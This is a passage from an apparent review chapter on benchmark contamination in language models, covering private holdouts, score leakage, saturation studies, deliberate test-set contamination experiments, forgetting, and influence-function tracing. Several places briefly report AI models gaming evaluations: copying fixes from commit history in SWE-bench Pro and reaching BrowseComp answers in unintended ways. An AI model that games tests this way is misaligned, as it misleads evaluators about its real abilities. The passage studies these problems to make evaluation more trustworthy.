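A secret question stays held out only if nobody who trains the model obtains it, but testing a closed model usually means sending the question to the company that runs it. Zhang, Da and colleagues sent GSM1K to several such companies. They believed the companies don't usually train on such material, but kept a few finished problems in reserve in case this was wrong. If a later model does better on the problems they sent than on the ones they kept, the sent problems have probably leaked.

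ARC-AGI, which grew out of Chollet's 2019 paper, has more than one hidden set. Testing a model that runs on a company's own servers means sending the puzzles there, so those models are tested on a "semi-private" set. The fully private set is for contest entries that run without internet access, so its puzzles never leave the organizers' computers. FrontierMath uses its holdout to check whether OpenAI's models have benefited from the company's access to the solutions for most of the benchmark. A gap between the models' scores on those problems and on the holdout could reveal this.

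Scores can leak information about a test even if its questions stay secret. Suppose a company has 20 versions of a model that would each get 50% right in the long run, and it tests them all on the same 100 secret questions. Each score has a standard error of five points. If the errors are independent, the best version will score about 59% on average, and the company may publish that result without having seen any of the questions. One remedy is the Ladder, an algorithm by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt that Recht and colleagues describe. It reports a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best, which limits what competitors learn from each submission.

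Secrecy also makes a benchmark harder to check. OpenAI found the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified by reading them, which outsiders can't do with a private set. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection and proposes publishing questions in a form that models can answer but can't learn from.

Their proposal relies on a difference between how models train and how they answer. When a model reads a question, it computes numbers for every token and stores them, so it can write an answer without rereading the text. Ordinary training needs the tokens themselves. A benchmark could therefore publish the stored numbers in place of the question, along with the answer in plain text. Al-Lawati and colleagues set three requirements:

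- Recovering the question from the numbers must be too difficult or expensive to do on a large scale.
- The model must give about the same answers as it would from the text.
- Testers must be able to convert the numbers for use in other models, since each model has its own internal format.

The first requirement may be the hardest to meet. A model that can answer a question from these numbers can probably also repeat the question if asked, and a developer could then train on the text. Conversion between models will also introduce errors, which a tester might mistake for a lack of ability. Al-Lawati and colleagues present this as a direction for research and call on others to develop the methods.

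### Questions about the future

Forecasting avoids most of these problems because the answer doesn't exist when the model is tested. No training set or website can contain the result of an election three months away. For the score to measure forecasting skill, the model must commit to its answer before the event, while the outcome is still uncertain. The test also needs many questions. A forecaster who gives events a 70% chance should expect three in ten of them not to happen, so a single result is weak evidence of skill.

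A quicker option is to ask an older model about events that happened after its training. This brings back the difficulties with cutoff dates, and any search tool the model uses must not return pages written after the event.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests on future events. If a team of automated forecasters tied with a team of professional forecasters in such a contest, memorized answers couldn't explain the result. The tie wouldn't prove the teams were equally good, though, since a longer contest might show a difference between them.

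The bots could still rely on familiar patterns, such as how often governments miss their own deadlines, but human forecasters do the same. A bot with web access might also find a betting market's odds on the same question and copy them, in which case its score partly reflects other people's judgment. (Open problems in mathematics have the same advantage as future events, provided that nobody has already solved them, which a later section discusses.)

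### Looking up answers during a test

Web access is a bigger problem when the answer already exists. Even if a question is absent from the training data, the model may find its answer on a web page during the test. The models that copied fixes from the commit history in SWE-bench Pro did something similar without the web. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached some answers on BrowseComp, a test of web research, in unintended ways. Correcting for this lowered its best score only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

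Whether looking something up is legitimate depends on the claim being tested, as it does with recall. A test of web research should involve searching, but finding a published answer key defeats its purpose. Testers can measure the effect of a lookup more easily than the effect of training. They can block the page and rerun the question with the same model, whereas removing a training text means training a new model.

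### Whether private benchmarks last longer

If exposure were the main reason that benchmarks stop being useful, private ones should last longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested this on 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores can no longer separate the best models and those models are near the highest level anyone has reached. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in that gap:

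R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, saturation = exp(−R²)

A value near 1 means the top five models are indistinguishable. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the top model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. With a standard error of 3.4 points, R is about 0.3 and the index is 0.92.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, although the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy isn't enough to keep a benchmark useful. They suggest that developers gradually optimize for a familiar type of test even if they never see the questions.

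That is plausible, and it would be a form of shallow generalization. The study found no sign that secrecy helps, but only four of its 60 benchmarks were private, so it could easily have missed a large benefit. If private benchmarks really saturated at a rate of one in four, half the rate of public ones, a sample of four would still contain two or more saturated benchmarks about a quarter of the time.

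Saturation is also different from contamination. If models really learn to solve grade-school problems, a private test of those problems will saturate just as a public one does. Akhtar and colleagues make this point and say that saturation can be good news when the benchmark is valid. Their finding doesn't show that private scores are as inflated as public ones, because they didn't measure inflation.

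The index also depends heavily on one technical choice. To stop large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the uncertainty as if each benchmark had only the square root of its number of questions, so 1,000 questions count as about 32. This gives LiveCodeBench, whose first and fifth models are 3.9 points apart, an index of 0.77. Counting all 1,000 questions gives an index close to zero, which means that the benchmark separates the top models well. When the researchers counted every question for all the benchmarks, the order stayed similar, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category. LiveBench, another regularly updated benchmark, had an index of 0.99 even though its best models scored only about 79%, so its top models were close together without having mastered the tasks.

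Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and ARC-AGI was among those that could still separate the best models. This could mean that the quality of questions matters more than their secrecy, although experts may also write harder questions.

### Trusting the ranking more than the score

Recht and colleagues' results suggest that a benchmark can still rank models correctly when its scores are too high. Moritz Hardt, the computer scientist who helped develop the Ladder, has built a broader argument around this. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he acknowledges the usual complaints, including that researchers overfit to benchmarks over time and that competition encourages gaming. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

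He explains their success by arguing that rankings carry over from one dataset to another much better than scores do. His evidence includes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, according to the Max Planck Institute's summary of the argument. According to the summary, rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

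This works less well for language models. In the ImageNot experiment, every model trained on the same data, so none had an unfair advantage. Language models train on different data, and one model's data may include far more of a particular kind of test than another's. GLM-4.6, for example, fell from fourth place to twelfth on new versions of the AIME 2024 problems.

One response is to give every model the same preparation before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems. The two rankings differed considerably without preparation, but agreed much better after each model had a short round of reinforcement learning on the task. Earlier studies had achieved this by fine-tuning the models on example questions, but the new method needs no separate training data.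 Rankings on GSM8K and a variant called GSM-Plus-mini already agreed, and the method did not change them.

These results suggest that unequal familiarity with a type of test causes much of the disagreement between rankings. But if all models are prepared equally, the ranking shows which does best after practice, while a customer may want to know which does best now. Equal preparation also doesn't make a model forget answers it has memorized, so a tester who suspects that a model has seen particular questions still needs new ones.

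### Access to the items and access to the ideas

In copyright terms, a held-out test removes access. A model can't have memorized the answer to a question that wasn't in its training data, just as a songwriter can't have copied a song they never heard. If the questions really are new, a high score comes close to establishing independent creation, which is a defence in copyright law.

But that defence covers only the work itself. Altai's rewritten program still followed a plan that came from ADAPTER. Likewise, a model can solve a secret problem with an idea it learned from a public one, or from a semantic duplicate that someone happened to write before the secret version. A tester who only wants to know whether the model can do school mathematics has no reason to object to that.

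To support a claim that a model can cope with unfamiliar ideas, the tester must not only keep the questions private but also compare them with what was already public and show that known methods don't solve them. Even ARC-AGI's fully private puzzles fall somewhat short of Chollet's stricter standard, which requires a task to be new to the developer as well as to the system. Developers haven't seen those puzzles, but they can tell from the published examples what kind to prepare for.

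## Training models on a known dose of test questions

A secret benchmark keeps test questions out of a model's training data. To measure how much exposure changes a score, researchers put test questions into the training data on purpose. They then know which questions the model saw and how often, and can compare its score with that of a version that never saw them.

For each item i, let Yᵢ(1) be the chance that a model answers correctly after training on the item, and Yᵢ(0) the chance after the same training without it. The exposure effect for a benchmark of n items is the average difference:

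effect = (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

This resembles the measure of copying as the saving that access brings, but for one particular model.

A model has either trained on a question or not, so nobody can observe the same model's score on that question both with and without the training. Other methods substitute another score for the missing one, such as the model's score on altered or new questions, which may be harder or easier than the ones it trained on. Researchers avoid this problem when they choose at random which questions to insert into the training data, because the inserted questions can then be easier than the rest only by chance.

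Researchers can train two models, one with the test questions in its training data and one without, or they can add a random half of the questions to one model's training data and compare its scores on the two halves. The second design takes less compute, but it misses any benefit that spreads from the inserted questions to the others.

### Reciting the solutions to MATH

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, chose the more compute-intensive design and trained a separate model for every dose. Their models came in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million weights. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH's 5,000 test problems, with solutions, into ordinary web text. Each model trained on 20 tokens per weight in total, so every extra copy replaced some web text. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies made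 up about 2% of the largest model's training data and about 20% of the smallest's.

With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies the scores jumped, and the most heavily contaminated models solved nearly every problem. The researchers then reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and separately changed the numbers but kept the wording. Either change eliminated the gain, and no reported score on the altered problems exceeded 0.04%, or two problems in 5,000.

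This is unusually clean evidence of retrieval, partly because the models had no mathematical ability and so couldn't work out answers they failed to recall. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and dose, so the results don't show how much a second training run would differ.

Their most striking claim is that a single copy of the test set can be worth more than unlimited computing power. It concerns the loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of the correct solutions, where p is the probability the model gives each token. They fitted the loss on MATH with a standard formula:

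L = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, and C₀ and α are fitted constants. As C grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, so E is the loss that would remain with infinite computation. For models trained without MATH, the estimate of E was 3.594. Almost all the models trained on even one copy had a lower loss than that. With 316 copies, E fell to 0.0347.

The claim is weaker than it sounds because the researchers extrapolated the limit from five small models. A loss of 3.594 corresponds to giving a typical correct token a probability of only 2.7%, and enough computation could probably improve on that. A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. The models trained on one copy assigned the solutions higher probability but still solved almost none of the problems.

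Schaeffer and colleagues also tested what weakens a model's memory of the test set. Training on up to 16 times as much text, with the number of copies of the test set fixed, raised the loss on MATH for heavily contaminated models and lowered it for clean ones. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training set lowered the test loss for models that had seen fewer than ten copies and raised it for those that had seen more. The more contaminated models did learn something from fine-tuning, since their predictions on altered problems mostly improved, but they lost more by forgetting the test solutions.

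A model's score also depends on the temperature used to generate its answers. At a temperature of 0, the model always writes the most probable next token, while at 1 it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the already tiny scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

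Long solutions suffer most from this randomness because one wrong token can derail the rest. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 every time, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time but a 400-token one only 2% of the time. In the experiment, models often became surer as they went along, and the loss at token t roughly followed E + A · t^(−α), with constants fitted separately for each model. There are three cases:

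- If E is clearly above zero, the chance of completing a solution shrinks exponentially with its length.
- If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the chance still shrinks toward zero, but more slowly.
- If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the chance levels off, so the model can recite solutions of any length. With A = 0.5 and α = 2, for example, it levels off at about 61%.

The researchers also found that widely used scoring software marked about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as wrong, so a model that recited every solution perfectly would have scored only about 70%.

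### Learning which code goes with which value

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026; not the Singh of the ConTAM study) tested recall of a single arbitrary fact, whereas the MATH models had to recall whole solutions. The experiment used 2,048 new task families, half with SQL database queries and half with short Python functions. Each task shows a unique code, which Singh calls a key, and four possible values. A private list matches each key to one of the values, and nothing in the task reveals which.

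In one Python family, for instance, the function keeps every record whose value is at least some threshold, and the options for that threshold are 3, 5, 7 and 9. A model that hasn't seen the list can only guess, and will be right a quarter of the time. Singh kept a family only if the right option passed all the hidden tests and each wrong one failed at least a quarter of them.

Singh trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a finished model, for Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. For each model and programming language, Singh trained adapter A on the right values for a random half of the families and adapter B on those for the other half. Each family therefore had one adapter trained on its answer and one that wasn't. The two adapters had otherwise similar training, so comparing them also cancels out any general effect of fine-tuning.

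Suppose adapter A trained on the threshold family above, and each adapter answers the task 16 times. If A is right 7 times and B 4 times, the effect for this family is 7/16 − 4/16, or 18.75 percentage points. For a family that B trained on, the effect is B's score minus A's. If B is right 4 times and A 5 times, the effect is −6.25 points, and the average for the two families is 6.25 points.

One family says very little. Even if both adapters were guessing independently, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 15 points. Averaging over 1,024 families reduces that to about half a point. These are the results, with accuracy in percent and effects in points:

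| Model and language | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect | Effect when reworded | Effect when restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83 | 28.05 | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65 | 31.85 | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01 | 35.67 | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98 | 29.24 | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All twelve effects are clearly above zero, but they are small given that each adapter was trained on every answer in its half 64 times. Perfect recall would have added 75 points. If a model either recalled a value or guessed, these results imply that it recalled between 4% and 14% of the values.

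The size of the effects depends heavily on Singh's settings, though. The adapters ran at between 28% and 44% of full strength, and the temperature was 1.8 for Gemma on SQL but 0.7 elsewhere. Singh fixed these settings before the main test but chose them separately for each combination. The table therefore can't show whether Gemma is more prone to memorize than Mistral, or SQL tasks more than Python ones. The margins of error also leave out variation from retraining the adapters.

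### Why rewording mattered in only one experiment

Rewording destroyed the benefit of exposure in the MATH experiment and left it intact in LeakScale. The two experiments differed in at least four ways:

| | MATH copies | LeakScale |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 34 to 344 million weights | 7 and 31 billion weights |
| Time of exposure | During pretraining | After all other training |
| What the model had to recall | A solution of 15 to 1,949 tokens | One of four values |
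| What survived rewording | The numbers and the answer | The key and the answer |

The last row probably explains most of the disagreement. Every version of a LeakScale task kept the same key and the same right answer. Even the restructured versions only renamed the database tables and columns, or the fields of the Python records. Half of the training examples left out the task and gave just the key, the four values and the answer. A model could therefore recall the answer from the key alone, much as some models recalled details of bug fixes when OpenAI's audit gave them a task ID. Singh's result shows that models can still recall answers after a question is reworded if it keeps an identifying code. Most benchmark questions have no such code, although a rare name or an odd combination of numbers might also identify a question.

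LeakScale also has no counterpart to the changed numbers in MATH, since Singh never gave an old key a new answer.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion weights to study memorization, inserting extra texts at known rates into the training data of one model in each pair. In a side experiment, it inserted only paraphrases of some texts. The models could then supply facts from the paraphrased biographies of invented people, sometimes from the person's name alone, which works like one of Singh's keys. But they failed on MMLU questions that they had seen only as paraphrases. Model size and stage of training were the same for both kinds of text, so what the model had to recall and the cue it received must matter.

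A model doesn't always need a distinctive cue, however. Llama 2 13B did much better on MMLU after Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on reworded versions of the questions, though it was larger than the Hubble models and saw the questions at the end of its training. A tester therefore can't assume that rewording a question will, or won't, stop a model from answering from memory.

### How later training weakens the memory

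Real training sets usually contain far less of a benchmark than these experiments did, and the model goes on to read a great deal else. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) studied what happens then. They combined seven multiple-choice benchmarks, kept 10,000 questions out of training and inserted others up to 144 times at random points. At 20 tokens per weight, a common guideline known as Chinchilla scaling, their models had these accuracies in percent:

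| Model size | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies raised accuracy by 6 to 16 points here, whereas ten copies of MATH barely helped. This is probably because answering a multiple-choice question requires only a slight preference for one option, while MATH requires a model to write out an answer without going wrong.

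But longer training removed much of the benefit. Twelve copies gave the smallest model an 18-point advantage when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, Bordt and colleagues could no longer detect any advantage. In another run they inserted all the copies early, and after five more Chinchilla amounts of clean text they found no difference even for questions inserted 144 times. The extra text had to be new, because a model that trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens never fully forgot the questions.

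*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after the same amount of further training. Very heavy exposure may therefore have a lasting effect.

Larger models forget as well. Bordt and colleagues showed a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, four benchmarks four times each. Its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining normal training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

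For models too large to experiment on, they roughly estimated forgetting from weight decay, which routinely shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If each step shrinks the weights by a thousandth of a percent, the direct contribution of an early update falls to 37% after 100,000 steps and to less than 1% after 500,000. Small models forgot faster than this calculation predicts, so it seems to overestimate how long the effect of training data lasts. It implies that Llama 3 405B had forgotten the first 10% of its training data by the end of training. But the researchers had to assume one of Llama's settings, and nobody has tested the prediction on that model.

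Contamination early in training is therefore the least worrying. In the Hubble experiments, models that saw the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training did not remember them at the end, while those that saw them in the last quarter remembered the most. Post-training comes even later, so a model has little chance to forget test questions it sees there, such as the ZebraLogic puzzles Olmo 3 saw.

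These findings seem contradictory because test questions in the training data can have a large effect or none. *The Contamination Paradox* (Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by a model's capacity, meaning its number of weights, and its incentive, meaning how much it can reduce its total training loss by memorizing the test set. The incentive depends on the test set's share of the training data, so a fixed number of copies becomes a smaller dose as the rest of the data grows.

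MATH scores jumped in the largest of the small models when the test set made up about 2% of the training data. To reach that share of the 15 trillion tokens that Llama 3 trained on, the test set would have to appear more than 200,000 times. Fewer copies could still have affected Llama 3, because larger models memorize at lower doses. The explanation in *The Contamination Paradox* also seems incomplete, because the order of the training data clearly matters, and a text's share of the data is the same whether it comes first or last.

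### Practice on similar material

An experiment can overstate the effect of seeing test questions if the comparison model has had no practice at the task. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) separated the effect of seeing the questions from that of practice by dividing each dataset into three equal parts. They gave one copy of GPT-2 Large extra training on the test part and another copy the same amount of training on a second part, which wasn't in the test. Both copies then trained on the third part.

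For summaries of news articles, training on similar material helped as much as training on the test itself. The model without extra training scored 27.2 and the other two scored 29.8 on a measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Someone who compared only the first model with the one that saw the test would have blamed contamination for a gain that similar material also produces. In question answering, training on the test questions usually helped more than training on similar material. The experiments used GPT-2, a very old model, and Palavalli and colleagues added the extra material near the end of training, when it has the most influence.

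Practice can also explain part of what looks like memory of a benchmark. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on some MuSR mysteries, it improved just as much on the rest. But after pretraining on some of a benchmark's questions, most of the Hubble models did no better on the others, and they did slightly worse on WinoGrande, a test of pronouns and common sense.

Developers can legitimately give a model practice on the kind of task a test uses, and some give much more than others. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined how far this distorts comparisons between models, using 56 models that had not been through post-training. With the same pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

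The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each benchmark: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the gap between them shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks. Giving this practice only to older models created a gap much like the original one.

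Memorized MMLU questions could also have given the newer models their lead, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. In the usual format, the prompt doesn't list the options, and the software checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation. Newer models had no advantage in that format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 11 or 12 points. On MMLU, their lead nearly disappeared when the options weren't listed. The newer models were evidently better at multiple-choice tests, and memory of particular questions can't easily explain why their advantage depended on the format.

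The result compares models that used equal amounts of computation. Developers were using more computation every year, so models may still have been improving. The result also predates today's reasoning models, which may differ from earlier models in ways that a short period of extra training can't make up for.

### From small models to frontier models

Both the MATH experiment and LeakScale were designed so that a model without exposure would fail or guess, which gives exposure the most room to raise the score. A frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may solve most of the questions anyway. If it would score 95% without exposure, exposure can add at most 5 points, whereas if it would score 20% on a harder benchmark, exposure can add up to 80. Experiments with models that can't do mathematics also can't show how a model behaves when it could either recall an answer or work it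 out.

Frontier models differ from these small ones in ways that could increase or reduce the effect of contamination. They can memorize more, but they also train on far more text, which dilutes each question. Their long post-training can then erase what they memorized or add new test-like material. The small models are good evidence that dose, timing and the type of question all matter, and that contamination can raise a score without any gain in ability. However, these results don't show how much to subtract from a frontier model's score.

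Artificial tasks have a related limitation. Nobody could work out the values in LeakScale, so accuracy above chance had to come from exposure. But few benchmarks consist of arbitrary facts, and a model that recalls a value for a key may not recall the solution to a problem.

A developer could measure the effect in its own model instead. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers insert a few test questions at known rates and use them to learn what memorization looks like in that model. They combine two estimates for every question: the probability m that the model trained on it, and the probability c that the model would have answered correctly otherwise. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score for the question is

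m · c + (1 − m) · y

When m is 0.8 and c is 0.4, a correct answer counts as 0.32 + 0.20 = 0.52 instead of 1. A simpler correction drops the questions that the model probably trained on. In simulations with the 8-billion-weight Hubble models, this worked when contamination was random but failed when mainly hard questions were contaminated, because the remaining questions were too easy.

Ten inserted questions were enough to calibrate the estimate of m. It identified questions with 64 or more copies almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on those with a single copy. The estimate of c needed much more data. The method also requires a developer to contaminate its own model slightly, but this appears to do little harm. Together, the inserted texts made up less than 0.1% of the Hubble models' training data, and the models' general abilities did not suffer.

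## Tracing what an answer depends on

In the experiments above, researchers put test questions into the training data and measured how the score changed. With a finished model, a tester has to work backwards from an answer to the training documents it depended on. An answer depended on a document if the model would not have given that answer without it. Shared wording is not a reliable sign of this, because a document with the same words as the answer may have made no difference, and the model may have needed a document that has no words in common with it.

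### Training with and without a document

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this question into a measurement. They trained many models on random subsets of the same data, so that any document x was in the training data of some models but not others. The counterfactual memorization of x is

mem(x) = average of M(x) over models trained with x − average of M(x) over models trained without x

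where M(x) is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the ones before. Suppose four models trained with a document predict 80%, 84%, 86% and 90% of its tokens, and four trained without it predict 36%, 39%, 41% and 44%. The averages are 85% and 40%, so the score is 0.45. For a standard notice that appears all over the web, the averages might be 95% and 93%. The score is then only 0.02, although every model can recite most of the notice.

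This is the exposure effect from the previous section, applied to any text and averaged over many training runs. One model of each kind would not be enough, because two runs also differ by chance. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained 400 models of about 112 million weights for each of three text collections. Every model saw a random quarter of about two million documents. Among news articles, texts in an unusual form, such as tables or passages in capital letters, scored highest, followed by reports of specific events. Some of the hardest texts scored low because the models couldn't learn them even when trained on them.

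The same 400 models can show how much training on one text helps with another. The formula stays the same, except that M measures accuracy on the second text. The effects were strongest between almost identical articles and weakened as the wording diverged. If the second text is a test question, a large effect from a single document would be good evidence of retrieval. But nobody can afford to train hundreds of frontier models to measure this. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses this definition as a reference point for developing a more efficient measure.

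### Why memorization can help with new cases

Vitaly Feldman devised the definition for systems that sort items into categories. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), he argued that such systems may need to memorize some examples to do well on new ones. Suppose a collection of bird photographs includes many rare species, with one picture of each. The system can't distinguish a mislabeled picture from one that shows a typical member of a species that will appear again. If it ignores all such pictures, it will fail on every rare species in the test. When rare species make up enough of the test, the best strategy is to memorize all of these pictures, including the useless ones.

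A system that recognizes a second photograph of a rare bird has generalized, but it could do so only because it had memorized the first. A high memorization score for a training document therefore does not prove that an answer based on it is illegitimate. Feldman's argument applies most clearly to facts about rare cases, and is a much weaker reason for a model to memorize the exact wording of a document or the answer key to a test.

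### When other documents supply the same thing

Counterfactual memorization can miss memorized text that exists in many copies. If a document has ten copies and each model trains on a random quarter of the data, about 92% of the models trained without one particular copy will still have seen at least one of the other nine. The average performance on the text is then high both for models trained with that copy and for models trained without it, so the score is close to zero. Among about 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found that scores fell as the number of duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39).

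They consider this an advantage, because they want to separate rare information from common knowledge. But it is a serious problem for someone testing for contamination, because a popular benchmark question copied on hundreds of websites could score zero even if the model had memorized the answer. Deleting exact copies isn't enough either. When Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues deleted passages and retrained their model, it still completed about 40% of them.

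The tester can remove all the equivalents of a question together if a search can find them. This works for the baker question and its rewordings, but not for the idea of taking a fraction of a number, which thousands of textbooks explain. Removing any one of those textbooks would change almost nothing, and removing them all would leave a model that was not trained on much of school mathematics.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

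Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate what would happen if a document had slightly more or less weight in training. The influence of a document x on some quantity f, such as the log-probability of an answer, is

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and L is its loss on the document. The symbol ∇ means the slope with respect to each weight, and H, the Hessian, describes how the slopes of the total training loss change as the weights change. The formula calculates how the document changed the weights, then how that change affected the answer.

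A model with a single weight shows how accurate the estimate is. If training minimizes the total squared distance to 2, 4 and 9, the weight settles at their average, 5. Without the 9, it would settle at 3, a change of −2. The influence function predicts a change of only −1.33 because it treats removing a third of the data as a small adjustment. With a thousand numbers instead of three, the estimate would be off by 0.1%.

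Larger errors arise with language models because their training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and because researchers have to approximate H, which would have 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. One approximation treats the model's layers as independent.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare how models recall facts with how they solve simple mathematics problems. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model they took 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line, and linear equations. The researchers then ranked 5 million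 documents from the pretraining data by their influence on each response:

| | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Does a document that influences one question also influence others? | Mostly not | Usually yes, if the questions need the same procedure |
| How often was the answer in the 500 most influential documents? | 55% of questions (smaller model), 30% (larger model) | Almost never |
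| How much did the model depend on single documents? | More | Usually much less |

For most of the slope questions, several of the 100 or so most influential documents showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation. The answers to some reasoning questions appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but those documents had little influence. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many examples and were not retrieving solutions. In copyright terms, the models seem to have used the method in these documents without copying the expression.

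The evidence is good for these questions, but the researchers chose types of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, so the results may not apply to an AIME problem that a model can barely solve. They also ignored the fine-tuning data, where test questions are especially likely to turn up. The scores measure influence on the probability of the whole response, not on whether it is correct. As a check, the researchers removed the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained the smaller model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random, so the rankings reflect real effects, at least in fine-tuning.

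A tester would also find low influence from each document if the model had memorized one solution that appeared on a thousand pages, because the influence would be divided among them. Those pages might not rank among the 500 most influential documents. But they would help with only one set of numbers, whereas the documents that did rank there helped with many questions of the same type.

Influence functions avoid retraining, but using them to rank the full pretraining data for a single question would still take about as much computation as pretraining itself. Ruis and colleagues therefore used a sample of 2.5 billion tokens.

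Training models on almost nothing but procedures tests the value of procedures more directly. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on particular types of sequences generated by simple algorithms improved particular skills in later algorithmic tasks. The sequences contained no facts about the world, so the models must have gained something more general from them. This supports Ruis and colleagues' interpretation, although it doesn't show what a large model relies on after training on ordinary text.

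### Removing memorized text from the weights

Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memorization in the weights instead of the documents. A small step in some directions, meaning combinations of weights that change together, sharply raises the loss on one memorized passage but barely affects other text. The loss averaged over a large body of text curves very little in those directions and much more in directions that many texts depend on.

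The researchers removed the directions with low average curvature. The edited models lost most of their ability to recite memorized passages. They mostly kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text in the prompt, but they became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without a text to consult.

The drop in arithmetic doesn't prove that the models had memorized individual answers. A general procedure for multiplication would also look like memorization by this measure if few texts needed it, and Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies on such specialized directions. If an edited model can no longer solve the baker question, it may have lost either the memorized answer or the ability to multiply 12 by 15, so a tester would have to check whether it also fails on new numbers.

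### Comparison with a model that never had access

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) turned the copyright defence of never having had access to a work into a mathematical definition, which they called near access-freeness. It compares the model with a "safe" model trained without the work c. For a prompt x, every possible output y must satisfy

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe(y | x)

If k is 3 and the safe model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing something too similar to c, the real model's chance is at most eight in a million.

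They also proposed a way to build such a model. The developer splits the training data in half, trains a model on each half, gives every output the lower of the two models' probabilities, and scales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a poem appears only in the first half. The first model recites it with a probability of 0.9, and the second with a probability of one in a million. The first model gives all other outputs a combined probability of about 0.1. If its probability for each of those outputs is also the lower of the two, then after scaling, the combined model recites the poem about once in 100,000 attempts.

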